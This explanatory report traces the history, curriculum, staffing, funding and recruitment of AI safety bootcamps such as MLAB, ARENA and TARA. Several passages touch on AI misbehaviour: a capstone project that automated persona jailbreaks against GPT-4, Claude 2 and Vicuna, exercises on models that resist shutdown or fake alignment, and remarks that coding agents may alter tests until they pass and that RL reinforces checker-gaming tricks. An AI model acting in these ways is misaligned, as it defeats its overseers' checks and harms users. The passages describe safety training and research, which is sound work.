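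MLAB's graduates were important to these courses. The hub especially wanted TAs who had completed MLAB, WMLB or the January camp. One January TA, Rudolf Laine, said the work was a way to revise what he had learned at the original MLAB. Former participants knew where people would get stuck, which was useful for a course whose files were not public.

Oxford's version of MLAB ran from 23 September to 7 October 2023, according to *Apply to a small iteration of MLAB to be run in Oxford*. An earlier notice, *Apply to a small iteration of MLAB in Oxford*, had given 16 September as the start. The organisers planned for just under ten participants and two or three TAs, and shortened the material in a similar way to WMLB. They still based the course on MLAB, although ARENA 2.0 had finished in London less than three months before.

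### Courses that copied ARENA

In 2025, another group in Oxford used ARENA instead. OAISI's *Apply to ARBOx2* (2025) announced the second run of a two-week bootcamp with a compressed ARENA syllabus. It ran from 30 June to 11 July. Participants had lectures in the morning and programmed in pairs for the rest of the day. About half the time went to interpretability and half to RL and replicating papers.

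The French organisation EffiSciences started ML for Good, the beginners' bootcamp that drew on both courses. The bootcamp's public files cover optimisers, transformers, reinforcement learning and induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall reported that ML for Good's organisers had asked to use some of ARENA's material. The pair had also heard from several European EA organisers and from people planning an interpretability course in Southeast Asia.

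The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) changed the format much more. It ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025 for people who could not leave work or study. Participants met on 14 Saturdays, with a different programming partner each week and one remote TA. Each Saturday covered roughly one day of ARENA. The whole five-week course would have taken 25 Saturdays, so the organisers left out RL and reserved the last three weeks for projects.

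Of TARA's 21 participants, 19 finished, which meant attending at least ten sessions and completing a project. Participants had paid a bond of 150 Australian dollars, which they would lose if they dropped out. TARA reported that some participants felt held back by differences in skill when they changed partners every week. Free venues and volunteer organisers helped keep spending to about 899 Australian dollars per participant. In *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*, Kyriacos had estimated that flying people in and housing them for a bootcamp like ARENA would multiply the budget by five to ten.

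AI Safety Montréal's course *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals* uses ARENA's exercises and takes TARA's curriculum as a guide. But each participant agrees on their own selection of material with an instructor, so people in the same room may be studying different chapters. The course offers sessions on 14 Saturdays between 21 November 2026 and 6 March 2027, with up to 12 people at each. The organisers state that it is not an ARENA programme.

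### Open files and self-study

MLAB's files were not public, but the course still spread through organisers who knew whom to ask for them. Publishing the exercises made such contacts less important. In its resources for independent learners, ARENA says that it had far more applicants than places and that the field needed ways to train more people. It set up a Slack group where learners could form study groups, and let them work at their own pace. By September 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall counted more than 300 members in the group and more than 2,800 visitors to the exercise site. By August 2026, according to Kaieda, GitHub users had made 777 forks, or copies, of ARENA's repository under their own accounts.

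ARENA's files are free to read, but Kaieda found no licence with them. Without a licence, copyright law normally requires the author's permission for reuse. TARA's organisers got permission from ARENA.

The exercises have reached people outside the movement's own courses. On the unsigned page *ARENA*, a programmer recalls working through them with a study group at "RC", apparently the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers in New York. Kaieda writes about them on the blog of Classmethod, a Japanese technology company. The organised courses have closer ties to effective altruism. Even TARA, which many participants took alongside ordinary jobs, found its Melbourne venue through the city's EA group.

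McDougall's answer to the worry about capabilities work rested on selecting participants. Open access also weakens that answer, because anyone can download the exercises. O'Rourke and McDougall gave this risk as one reason for leaving topics such as adversarial attacks and evals out of the third run. The counterargument is that ordinary machine learning courses already cover most of the fundamentals, so publishing another version adds little, though this is less true of ARENA's more specialised chapters.

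No one knows how many people finish the exercises alone. TARA's graduates put their chances of completing ARENA's curriculum independently at 41.8% on average, and nine of the 19 said 30% or less. These are guesses by people who had chosen a structured course and enjoyed it. They also had not finished the full curriculum, since TARA covered only part of it.

Judging by the two learners' logs, people working without a cohort may do only the parts they want. Rushing's entries for the virtual programme jump from week three to week six after a break, and include a GPT-2 that did not work as expected. As of August 2026, Kaieda had worked through parts of the first two chapters but had not started the other three. Kaieda mostly had trouble keeping track of array shapes, the problem MLAB's preparatory exercises were meant to address.

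Kaieda did have help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was not available to MLAB's participants in 2022. It answered questions about why a solution worked and helped set up experiments beyond the exercises. The agent replaces some of what a TA does, though a learner can also let it write the answer. It does not provide the contacts and motivation that McDougall valued at MLAB2. Kaieda still hopes to attend the London course after finishing the exercises.

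## What ARENA teaches and how its content has changed

ARENA's London course has an optional week on neural networks, then one week on transformers and interpretability, one on reinforcement learning, one on evals, and a final week for the capstone project. ARENA kept this structure in the call for its ninth run. Before they arrive, participants do about eight hours of reading and exercises on PyTorch, linear algebra and einops, a library for rearranging arrays.

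### The optional first week

The first week still covers the topics from MLAB, such as the ResNet and backpropagation. The outline also lists two kinds of network that generate images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces fake images, a second learns to tell them from real ones, and the first learns to produce images that the second classifies as real. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress each image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them, and it can then generate new images from new numbers.

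Most people take the optional week, and ARENA reports that only two of the 27 people who joined the eighth run skipped it. The week's description is out of date, since it lists help with using GPT-3 and GPT-4 for study, and both models were several generations old by October 2026.

### Transformers and the induction-head exercise

In the second week, participants build GPT-2 and then study what happens inside such models. Early on, they look for induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text.

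In the induction-head exercise, a model reads a random sequence of tokens and then the same sequence again. If GPT-2 gave each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, its loss would be ln(50,257), or about 10.8 nats per token (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information). No method can do better on average during the first copy, because nothing in a random sequence predicts the next token. GPT-2 usually does worse, because it was trained on real text and gives higher probability to tokens that would make sense together.

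The loss falls sharply on the second copy. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, for example, the loss is −ln(0.9), or about 0.1 nats. A random sequence contains no grammar or memorised phrases, so the model must be using the first copy to predict the second.

It does this with attention heads, which are separate attention calculations that run side by side in each layer. Suppose "lamp" is followed by "seven" in the first copy. A head in an early layer looks back one place from "seven" and adds the information that the previous token was "lamp". When "lamp" appears again, an induction head in a later layer searches for a position whose previous token was "lamp", finds "seven", and raises the probability that "seven" comes next. The model needs at least two layers for this because the second head uses the information the first one adds.

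A learner can recognise these heads by where they attend. If the sequence has 50 tokens, the token to copy is always 49 places back. A head that puts most of its attention there throughout the second copy is probably an induction head. Switching it off and measuring the loss again shows whether the model depends on it.

Researchers study induction heads because these heads may explain much of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without further training. Experiments show that the heads cause this ability in small models that have only attention layers. For larger models, the original evidence was mostly that the heads and the ability appear at the same point in training.

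Participants can go on to the IOI exercises, which use the sentence about Mary and John. The TransformerLens documentation divides the model's method into three steps: find the names in the sentence, identify the one that appears twice, and predict the other. Later exercises cover steering, which means adding a chosen set of numbers to a model's internal calculations to change its behavior.

### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

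The RL week starts with small simulated tasks from Gym, a library that OpenAI released for testing RL programs. Participants write a policy-gradient agent, then one that uses PPO, and later apply RL to language models.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model of RLHF with a program that checks each answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem or by running tests on code. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is one way to train on such rewards.

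For each question, the model writes a group of answers. Suppose it writes four, and the checker gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5. GRPO converts each reward r into an advantage, which measures how well the answer did compared with the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update changes the model's weights to make the tokens in the first and fourth answers more likely and those in the second and third less likely. As in PPO, once a token's probability has changed by a set proportion, often 20%, a limit stops the update from pushing it much further.

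PPO normally trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory and computing time. If only one of the four answers is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards, so training needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

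Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake in its reasoning but still reaches the right number, the update reinforces the mistake. It also reinforces any trick that gets a bad answer past the checker.

The week also covers low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged, trains two thin matrices B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights. If B is 768 × 8 and A is 8 × 768, together they have 12,288 weights, about 2% as many.

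### Evals and the capstone project

Participants begin the evals week with threat modelling, working out how a model could cause harm and what behaviour would be a sign of it. They write multiple-choice questions based on this, use a language model to generate more, and test current models with Inspect, a software library from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They then build agents, programs that run a language model in a loop and give it tools such as a command line. They also improve the program around the model, because a poor setup can make the model look less capable than it is. AI control is an optional topic.

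Some participants in the eighth run wanted clearer guidance on what makes an eval good, including how to choose baselines and judge statistical significance. For example, a model that guesses at random on 100 questions with four options each will get 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.3, so a score of 30 is very weak evidence that the model has any ability.

Participants can use the capstone to extend the paper they reproduce or to pursue a project they propose themselves. One project in the second run automated a way to get language models to play characters who ignore the usual safeguards. The method drew harmful answers from GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna 33B in tests covering 43 kinds of misuse. Another project searched the internals of a larger version of GPT-2 for signs of whether a statement was true.

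### Dropping training at scale and adding evals

After training at scale received weak ratings in the second run, O'Rourke and McDougall decided to drop it as a separate chapter and move its most important parts elsewhere. The ninth run's topic list does not include GPUs or parallel training, although other exercises may still cover some of the material. Graduates may therefore never have split a model across several processors, which is a disadvantage if they want to experiment on very large models.

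O'Rourke and McDougall had left evals out of the third run partly because they wanted to develop the material with specialists. ARENA introduced the evals week in the fourth run because, according to its report on that run, evals had become crucial to AI safety and the organisers knew of no high-quality teaching material on safety evals.

Twelve of the 33 participants filled in a form about the new week, rating it 4.9 out of 7 for enjoyment and 5.0 for usefulness. The most common complaint was about bugs in the code. The organisers decided to put less emphasis on writing prompts by hand and more on agents and the software for running evals.

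In the fifth run, the organisers moved the evals week to after RL, which made little difference to how participants engaged with it. ARENA reported that participants still felt more able to get through evals by themselves than any other section. For the sixth run, the organisers rebuilt the agent exercises in Inspect, which ARENA by then considered the industry standard. Participants in the eighth run estimated that they could have learned the evals material alone in 1.3 weeks, compared with 2.4 weeks for interpretability and 3.3 for RL. They often found the evals exercises less polished than earlier ones, with less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track.

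Shlegeris argued for small exercises mainly because they give fast feedback, and evals are harder to teach that way. It is harder to test automatically whether a set of questions measures deception than whether an attention layer gives the right output. Material that is easy to learn alone can still be useful, and several people who criticised the week wanted ARENA to keep it.

### The 2026 expansion

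After the seventh run, in early 2026, the organisers completed what ARENA called the biggest expansion of its material so far, mainly because methods in AI safety can become obsolete within months. On 27 February, in *New ARENA material*, McDougall announced eight new sets of exercises, each with one or two days of work. Three are on interpretability, and the other five form a new chapter called Alignment Science. David Quarel wrote new exercises on RLVR for the RL week.

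The first interpretability set is on linear probes, which test whether a model's internal numbers contain a particular piece of information. The learner runs a model on many true and false statements and records the list of numbers, a, that one layer produces for each. The learner then fits weights w and a constant b to make w·a + b positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. If the formula also works on new statements, the information is present in a simple form, though the model may not use it.

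Participants reproduce Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth*, a paper on true and false statements, as well as deception-detection work by the safety organisation Apollo Research. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind use probes as a low-compute first check for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer, in ordinary words, questions about the numbers inside a model. Participants write the code that gives the oracle those numbers, then use the oracle to study how fine-tuning has changed a model. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists this research under December 2025, less than three months before McDougall turned it into exercises.

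An attribution graph maps how a model reached a particular answer. It links features, which are patterns in the model's internal numbers that often match recognisable concepts, and shows how much each feature contributed to later ones. Participants calculate the links from gradients and remove the weak ones before they use a ready-made library. This order addresses a complaint from some ARENA 2.0 participants that libraries hid the details.

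The Alignment Science chapter has these five sets:

| Set | Subject | What participants do |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Models that behave badly in many situations after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour | Study small models with this problem, grade their answers with another model, and try steering them |
| Science of misalignment | Models that resist shutdown or pretend to share a training goal | Vary the test to see whether a harmless explanation fits |
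| Reasoning model interpretability | Which steps in a model's written reasoning affect its answer | Replace individual steps and compare the results |
| LLM psychology and persona vectors | How a model represents the character it is playing | Push a model away from its usual assistant character, then limit the change |
| Investigator agents | Using one model to test another over a long conversation | Build a small version of Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool |

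In the reasoning set, participants remove one step from a model's reasoning, have the model continue from that point many times, and compare the answers with those it gives when the step is kept. If 90 of 100 continuations reach the right answer with the step but only 50 of 100 without it, the step probably matters to the answer, even if the model's later reasoning never refers to it.

The new chapter partly addresses the complaint that these bootcamps teach little about alignment. ARENA participants can now spend a day deciding what would count as evidence that a model is only pretending to be aligned. They also practise ruling out simpler explanations, such as the model having misunderstood its task.

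In the call for the eighth run, ARENA described the additions as minor and put some alignment science into the week on transformers and interpretability, rather than giving the chapter its own week. After the run, participants reported that some of the new sets took too long for a single day. Several found the interpretability week more intense than the others, and some said they and others had got through only about half of the intended material. More choice is useful to people studying alone, but a London cohort still has only five days for the subject.

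Participants in the eighth run most often asked for material on working with coding agents, red teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) and scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people cannot easily check), and for more on AI control. Some also asked for model organisms, which are models that researchers train to behave badly so that they can study them. The call for the ninth run mentions model organisms, though it is unclear whether this means new exercises. The emergent misalignment exercises already use such models, and in February McDougall was looking for someone to write exercises on training them.

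### A new site and new advice about AI help

In 2026, ARENA also moved its exercises to a new learning site from separate pages made with Streamlit, a tool for turning Python programs into websites. The organisers had been planning better online support since the fifth run, when they concluded that it would do more good than further small improvements to the London course. They hoped to help independent learners and groups teaching ARENA's material elsewhere.

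The site has a planner that suggests what to study each day, and a sidebar where learners can ask a language model about the exercises. ARENA plans to add user accounts and progress trackers. The exercises still come from the same public files, so learners can also use them without the site.

McDougall changed the advice on using AI at the same time. ARENA had recommended doing the exercises without GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, because details such as the matrix multiplications in attention were worth working out by hand. McDougall still saw some value in this, but now suggested that more people use language models to move faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile.

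McDougall gave three reasons to use ARENA's exercises rather than give a coding agent a research paper and ask it to reproduce the results: ARENA's code is tested, its explanations place each topic within the wider field, and some exercises show how research goes wrong. In one, a steering experiment fails and the learner has to find out why. A coding agent might instead change the test until it passes. The failed experiments are probably the strongest reason to use the exercises, because working code becomes less of an advantage as coding agents improve.

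### Interpretability's share of the course

O'Rourke and McDougall criticised ARENA 2.0 for spending too much time on mechanistic interpretability compared with other approaches to alignment. They had good reasons for teaching it, because experiments give quick feedback, beginners can do them without much computing power, and many problems are still open. But they thought interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because courses like ARENA had made it easy to learn. They wanted to cover other subjects in as much depth, including scalable oversight and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to make it fail.

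The course now divides its time more evenly among topics. Transformers and interpretability took up eight of the 24 exercise days in the second run, or a third. Since the fourth run they have had one week in four, as have RL and evals each. Their share of the time outside the fundamentals fell from 42% to 33%. Some of the interpretability week now goes to alignment science.

The organisers have done less to broaden the choice of exercises. Three of the eight sets added in 2026 are about interpretability, and the Alignment Science sets on reasoning and personas also involve much work on models' internals. O'Rourke and McDougall proposed doing more on adversarial training and scalable oversight, but three years later neither is on the ninth run's topic list.

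Many participants like the emphasis on interpretability. Some in the sixth run wanted two weeks on it. ARENA asked each cohort from the fifth run onwards to name its favourite part of the course:

| Run | Fundamentals | Transformers and interpretability | RL | Evals | Capstone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 6.0 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 7.0 | 1 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 8.0 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 3 (includes careers sessions) |

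Across the four runs, 40 of 110 people chose transformers and interpretability, and nine chose evals. This shows what participants enjoyed, but it is weak evidence of what the field needs, especially since interest in interpretability may have drawn some of them to ARENA. One participant in the eighth run asked whether the course should emphasize interpretability less because the industry's priorities were changing.

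Neel Nanda, whose notebooks and software underlie much of the chapter, has argued that interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be one safeguard among several. MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, teaches this argument in its course, where interpretability and evals share a week. ARENA's ninth run also included "pragmatic interpretability", a name that probably comes from a December 2025 essay that appears among McDougall's posts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues for judging methods by whether they help with concrete safety problems. By that standard, a simple probe that catches misuse could be more useful than a complete explanation of how GPT-2 chooses between the names Mary and John.

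## Founders, staff, funders and venues

Redwood's staff ran MLAB in the office where they worked. ARENA began as a former MLAB participant's project, and since its second run it has used offices that other organisations set up. Both programmes relied on grants from Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

### The people behind MLAB

Shlegeris and Ruggeri designed the curriculum for the first run. Redwood Research and its co-organiser, Lightcone Infrastructure, said that engineers from alignment organisations would teach it. Oliver Habryka leads Lightcone. Max Nadeau helped organise the second run.

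Shlegeris had been in contact with effective altruism since at least 2014, when 80,000 Hours published an interview with him. The announcement describes Ruggeri only as a co-founder of App Academy, and helping to design the course for Redwood is not evidence that Ruggeri belonged to the movement. Redwood and Lightcone invited effective altruists and used Constellation, which is clearer evidence of ties to the movement.

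### ARENA's founder and staff

Callum McDougall founded ARENA soon after taking part in MLAB2, and had already worked with an effective altruism organisation on the April 2022 survey. On the EA Forum, McDougall lists about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team and a current interpretability job at Google DeepMind.

Other people from large AI companies help with the course. In the seventh run, the three guest speakers for the interpretability week were McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, all from Google DeepMind. ARENA also invited a research engineer from Meta that winter, and the eighth run had a speaker from UK AISI. ARENA's contacts now extend well beyond the organisations that shared an office with MLAB. But McDougall and Nanda had both attended MLAB2, so a speaker's current employer is a poor guide to the network they came from.

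McDougall ran ARENA 2.0 with Kathryn O'Rourke. Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, met most of the participants individually to discuss their capstone projects and how to do independent research. McDougall handed over most of the work after the third run.

In the fourth run, according to ARENA, James Fox was director, Gracie Green handled operations, and Chloe Li led the programme and designed curriculum material with James Hindmarch. When ARENA published its report on that run, it was advertising for an operations lead. Joly Scriven held that post by the sixth run, with Hindmarch as programme lead and David Quarel as head TA, and all three kept these roles through the eighth. Li returned as a TA for the sixth run, and Fox became an adviser.

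The team is small for a course that runs three times a year, and its members do several jobs. Hindmarch wrote the exercises on AI control, and Nicky Pochinkov, a TA, also looked after the computing infrastructure. The organisers have automated some of the daily work. Participants fill in a two-minute form each evening, and a program uses their answers to pair them with people they program well with. ARENA pays its TAs, and in early 2026 it hoped to hire someone full-time to write and update exercises.

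Fox is the clearest personal link between ARENA and its venue. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, lists Fox on LISA's team alongside Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith of MATS. McDougall was on LISA's advisory board with Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who later gave careers talks to ARENA's participants. ARENA and LISA therefore share people with each other and with some of the organisations that participants hope to join.

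ARENA's reports describe what Hindmarch, Scriven and Quarel do but not whether they consider themselves effective altruists. Funding is much better evidence of how much ARENA depends on the effective altruism movement than their appointments, which are not evidence either way.

### Who paid for MLAB

In 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to Redwood totalling $9.42 million. In 2022, it recommended another $10.7 million over 18 months. Much of the money for the grants Open Philanthropy recommends comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures lists $8.79 million for Redwood in November 2021, when Redwood was taking applications for the first MLAB.

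All of this funding was general support, which Redwood could spend as it chose, and no grant was specifically for the bootcamp. The bootcamp's cost is not public, but it was probably a small part of Redwood's budget. Even at $20,000 per participant, a first run with 28 people would have cost $560,000, or about 6% of the 2021 grants.

Redwood could therefore cover participants' costs without raising money for each run, and could stop running the course without losing its main source of income. ARENA has no research organisation supporting it and needs grants for the teaching itself.

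### ARENA's grants

Open Philanthropy's first grant for ARENA was $18,800, in February 2023. The first run had probably finished by then, so the grant may have paid for preparing the second. Two larger grants followed around May. Open Philanthropy recommended $223,569 for Conjecture, a London alignment company, to host the programme. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support* (2023) records the other grant, $146,165 for AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field.

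The table gives the latest published amounts, in pounds where the grant was in pounds. The last column divides each grant by the number of people in the runs it probably paid for.

| Date | Amount | Runs probably covered | Amount per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | $18,800 | uncertain | uncertain |
| About May 2023 | $369,734 in two grants | 2.0 | at most $23,100 |
| November 2023 | £80,268 | 3.0 | £7,300 |
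| July 2024 | £245,895 | 4.0 | £7,450 |
| January 2025 | £845,790 | 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0 | £10,070 |

Two of these amounts changed after Open Philanthropy first published them. It originally announced £100,000 for the November 2023 grant, but a later entry in its grants database gives £80,268. The 2025 grant rose from £817,200 to £845,790 in May 2025. The original amount would have been about £9,730 per participant.

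ARENA described its seventh run, in January and February 2026, as part of its "2025 grant period", so the 2025 grant probably covered three runs. Those runs had 84 participants. The July 2024 grant is easier to match to the fourth run, which began that September, before the next grant came in January.

The grants total about $1.84 million. The only funder the organisers thank in their reports on the fourth, seventh and eighth runs is Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. ARENA does not say how much it received for the eighth run, and the size of any 2026 grant is uncertain.

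All of ARENA's known grants came from one grantmaker, which also supported Redwood and has long been the largest funder of work connected with effective altruism. ARENA could therefore depend on the movement's money even if it recruited every participant from ordinary software companies, though it may also have had smaller donors or other income.

### What the cost per participant includes

ARENA 2.0 looks much more expensive than later runs. The highest estimate is $23,100 per participant (roughly £18,500 at the time), which assumes that only the 16 people who answered the exit survey attended. With 25 participants, the most ARENA had planned for, it would be about $14,800. O'Rourke and McDougall acknowledged that the run was "quite expensive" and thought they could get most of the benefit on a much tighter budget.

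Course length explains part of the difference. The weekly figure per participant is at most £3,100 for the second run, about £1,800 for the third, £1,500 for the fourth and £2,000 for the next three.

O'Rourke and McDougall expected LISA to lower the cost per desk. Some of that cost may have moved to LISA's budget, because Open Philanthropy was funding the office too. Open Philanthropy gave LISA $237,000 in November 2023. The next grants were £563,600, recorded in Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2024), and £1,268,000, recorded in Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025). Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* also lists £640,000 over two years, which may overlap with the other grants.

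If the £563,600 from July 2024 paid for the office until the next grant arrived eight months later, and 90 people used it, five weeks at a desk would have cost roughly £900. Adding this to the £7,450 for ARENA's fourth run gives £8,350. If ARENA paid rent to LISA from its own grant, the £7,450 already includes some of that £900.

The grant totals also leave out the value of participants' time. ARENA covers travel, visas, accommodation and meals but does not pay stipends. Someone earning £60,000 a year who took five weeks of unpaid leave would lose about £5,800 before tax. Students may lose much less. The grants may also exclude the guest speakers' time and McDougall's work on the course alongside a job at Google DeepMind.

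Some of the money probably helped people who never came to London. ARENA's staff wrote exercises, supported independent learners and built the new learning site. Attributing all of the spending to the 84 people who attended overstates the cost of the London course.

Accommodation is one reason costs may have risen after the fourth run. Several participants in that run complained about maintenance problems and long journeys, and the organisers planned to spend more. For the seventh run, they replaced separate Airbnb properties with one building in Dalston, near LISA. This cost slightly more, but participants liked it and got to know each other better. The eighth cohort stayed in Canary Wharf, 40 minutes from the office, in rooms without air conditioning during several heatwaves. High summer demand for group accommodation can raise prices and leave ARENA with fewer choices.

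### The question about cost-effectiveness

One reader of the fourth impact report welcomed the results but said they were hard to judge without knowing the cost. Four of 33 participants had full-time AI safety jobs by the end, but that figure alone is not enough to compare ARENA with another course. The reader also questioned ARENA's description of itself as a comparatively low-cost way for people to test whether the field suited them. Five weeks with all expenses paid did not seem cheap next to a hackathon run by Apart, which organises short AI safety research events.

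ARENA replied that it was confident the course was among the most cost-effective in technical AI safety, because participants were highly selected, 24 more were pursuing or planning to pursue jobs in the field, and not paying stipends kept the marginal cost per person low. It also said that a hackathon could introduce people to the field but could not replace four weeks of training.

The reply did not include a total. Another reader found the £245,895 grant on Open Philanthropy's website and asked whether it had paid for the run. That reader also asked whether the four people had found their jobs through LISA, and what would have happened without ARENA.

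Marginal cost is useful for deciding whether to admit one more person. If that person's travel, food and housing cost £4,000, admitting them adds about that much to the total, because staff and teaching material cost much the same either way. Someone deciding whether to fund ARENA at all needs the full cost, and £7,450 per participant is the better starting point.

The value of the grant depends heavily on how many careers the course changes. Dividing it by the four people who already had jobs gives about £61,500 each. If all 24 of the others also found jobs, the figure would be about £8,800. Both figures include any jobs that people would have found without ARENA. At the end of the eighth run, six people had confirmed AI safety jobs, and all six had secured them before the course began.

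ARENA's answer about hackathons is a convincing defence of the training but a weaker reply to the reader's complaint, which was about testing fit. Two of the 33 participants became less sure that AI safety was right for them. They might have learned the same thing at a weekend event for much less money, though it would not have tested whether they could cope with weeks of difficult technical work.

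TARA, the Saturday course in Australia, spent roughly £430 per participant, less than a tenth of ARENA's figure, but it taught less and did not provide housing. Whether ARENA is worth the extra cost depends largely on how much participants gain from studying full-time and working in an office full of AI safety researchers.

### Constellation and the MATS office

MLAB's participants worked at Constellation near staff from Redwood, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Lightcone, the Alignment Research Center and Open Philanthropy, which funded Redwood. They could join the communal lunches and events, where they might meet possible employers. The organisers advertised these as a good opportunity to make friends and connections.

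ARENA moved into a London office that MATS was using. Open Philanthropy had paid Conjecture to provide office space and operations support for scholars who continued their MATS fellowship in London. ARENA 2.0 arrived in May 2023, and its participants worked near these scholars and other alignment researchers.

In the exit survey, 13 of 16 respondents strongly agreed that they had more valuable connections in the alignment field, two agreed, and one disagreed. Some said they had realised how much they valued working on alignment with others. MATS scholars benefited too, since many wanted to study ARENA's exercises. Six of the 15 people in Neel Nanda's MATS group rated the material among the three most helpful resources in their training.

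### LISA

LISA opened in September 2023, four months before ARENA moved in. Other early tenants included Apollo Research, the interpretability company Leap Labs, the London extension of MATS, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. LISA became a registered charity in January 2025.

LISA's office is in Shoreditch, in east London, and by autumn 2024 it held about 80 to 100 people. The call for ARENA's ninth run lists more fellowships there, including LASR Labs and Pivotal. LISA also hosts seminars, workshops and discussion groups. Participants can therefore meet people at several stages of an AI safety career there.

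ARENA asked participants to rate the value of being at LISA out of 10. The average was 8.9 in the fourth run, 9.9 in the seventh and 9.4 in the eighth. In the seventh, 26 of 29 people gave it a 10 and the other three gave it a 9.

Much of the praise was for unplanned conversations. One participant in the fourth run called "bumping elbows with senior researchers" wildly valuable. Another met and learned from a LASR team working on a project similar to their own. In the eighth run, participants repeatedly said they learned most about the field at lunches and dinners, including about jobs and fellowships they had not known about. Some participants in the seventh run said it was the first place where they had not felt alone in their interest in AI safety.

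Such contact could matter most to people from ordinary software jobs, who are less likely to know anyone in the field. One participant in the fourth run, who said they had been an outsider, particularly valued the connections. LISA may add fewer new contacts for people who already work in AI safety, although participants from other fellowships also valued the exchange.

The ratings do not show how much of the benefit comes from LISA itself. ARENA asked about being there in person, so a high score could reflect the company of other participants, the TAs or five weeks away from other work. "I don't think I would have succeeded remotely," one person wrote after the seventh run. That is a good argument for meeting in person, but not necessarily at LISA, since the participants had no other venue to compare it with.

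The office has also become crowded. Four participants in the eighth run said that congestion affected their concentration, and some complained about talks held beside the main working area. Of the 26 respondents, 21 still gave LISA a 10, and the other five must have averaged about 7. ARENA wants to teach more people, but a larger cohort in the same office could make it harder to work there.

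## How participants were recruited and selected

### MLAB's calls for applicants

Anyone could apply to MLAB, but the organisers intended the first run mainly for effective altruists. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure announced it on the EA Forum and hoped for a mix of students, young professionals, and people with a track record in alignment or EA who wanted to brush up on machine learning. Applications closed on 15 November 2021. The organisers made decisions as applications came in and aimed to answer everyone by 22 November, six weeks before the course began.

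Redwood Research posted the call for MLAB's second run on the EA Forum and LessWrong on 6 May 2022 and gave people three weeks to apply. Applicants filled in a form, took online tests and then talked to a member of staff. The first run probably used similar steps, since Redwood copied most of the second call's questions and answers from the first call.

Redwood also accepted applications from people who might not do machine learning in the long term, such as those planning theoretical alignment work or movement building. It stated a preference for people interested in "AI alignment or other parts of effective altruism". This wording counted alignment as part of EA, so an engineer who wanted to work on alignment would have met the preference without belonging to the movement. The engineer would still have had to see the call for applications, most likely on one of the two forums.

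### What ARENA asked for

ARENA's organisers asked applicants to care about AI safety, not to commit to effective altruism. The table compares the calls.

| Run | What the organisers wanted besides technical skill | Expected time for the form | Help with costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB1 | "technically talented effective altruists" | not given | Travel, housing and food |
| MLAB2 | Strong preference for people who wanted to work on alignment or other parts of EA | not given | Travel, housing and food, with help getting a visa |
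| ARENA 2.0 | Care about AI safety | 20–30 minutes | Planned stipend of $3,000–4,500, travel, lunch and dinner |
| ARENA 3.0 | Care about AI safety | 20–30 minutes | £500 for travel, £1,000 for housing, up to £500 for a visa, and meals |
| ARENA 4.0 | Probably the same | up to 1 hour | Reasonable travel costs, housing, meals and visa assistance |
| ARENA 5.0 | Care about AI safety | up to 90 minutes | The same |
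| ARENA 6.0–8.0 | Genuinely care about AI safety, and understand how they might best contribute to it | about 90 minutes | The same |
| ARENA 9.0 | The same | up to 90 minutes | All travel and visa costs, housing and meals |

The change from effective altruism to AI safety happened in one step, between MLAB2 and the April 2023 call for ARENA's second run, which a different organiser wrote. It is not evidence that ARENA gradually moved away from effective altruism. ARENA 2.0 still had the same main funder as Redwood and shared its offices with MATS.

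ARENA changed the wording again in June 2025, in the call for its sixth run. It had previously given a computer science degree or work as a software engineer as examples of what would make someone a strong programmer. Now it wrote that it looked for no single profile and that recent participants had come from diverse backgrounds. This sounds more open, but besides good Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability, ARENA now also asked for a "solid understanding" of how the applicant might best contribute to technical AI safety. A programmer who is worried about AI but has read little about the research would find that harder to meet than the old request to care about the subject. ARENA kept the same three criteria for the seventh, eighth and ninth runs.

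### Where ARENA advertised

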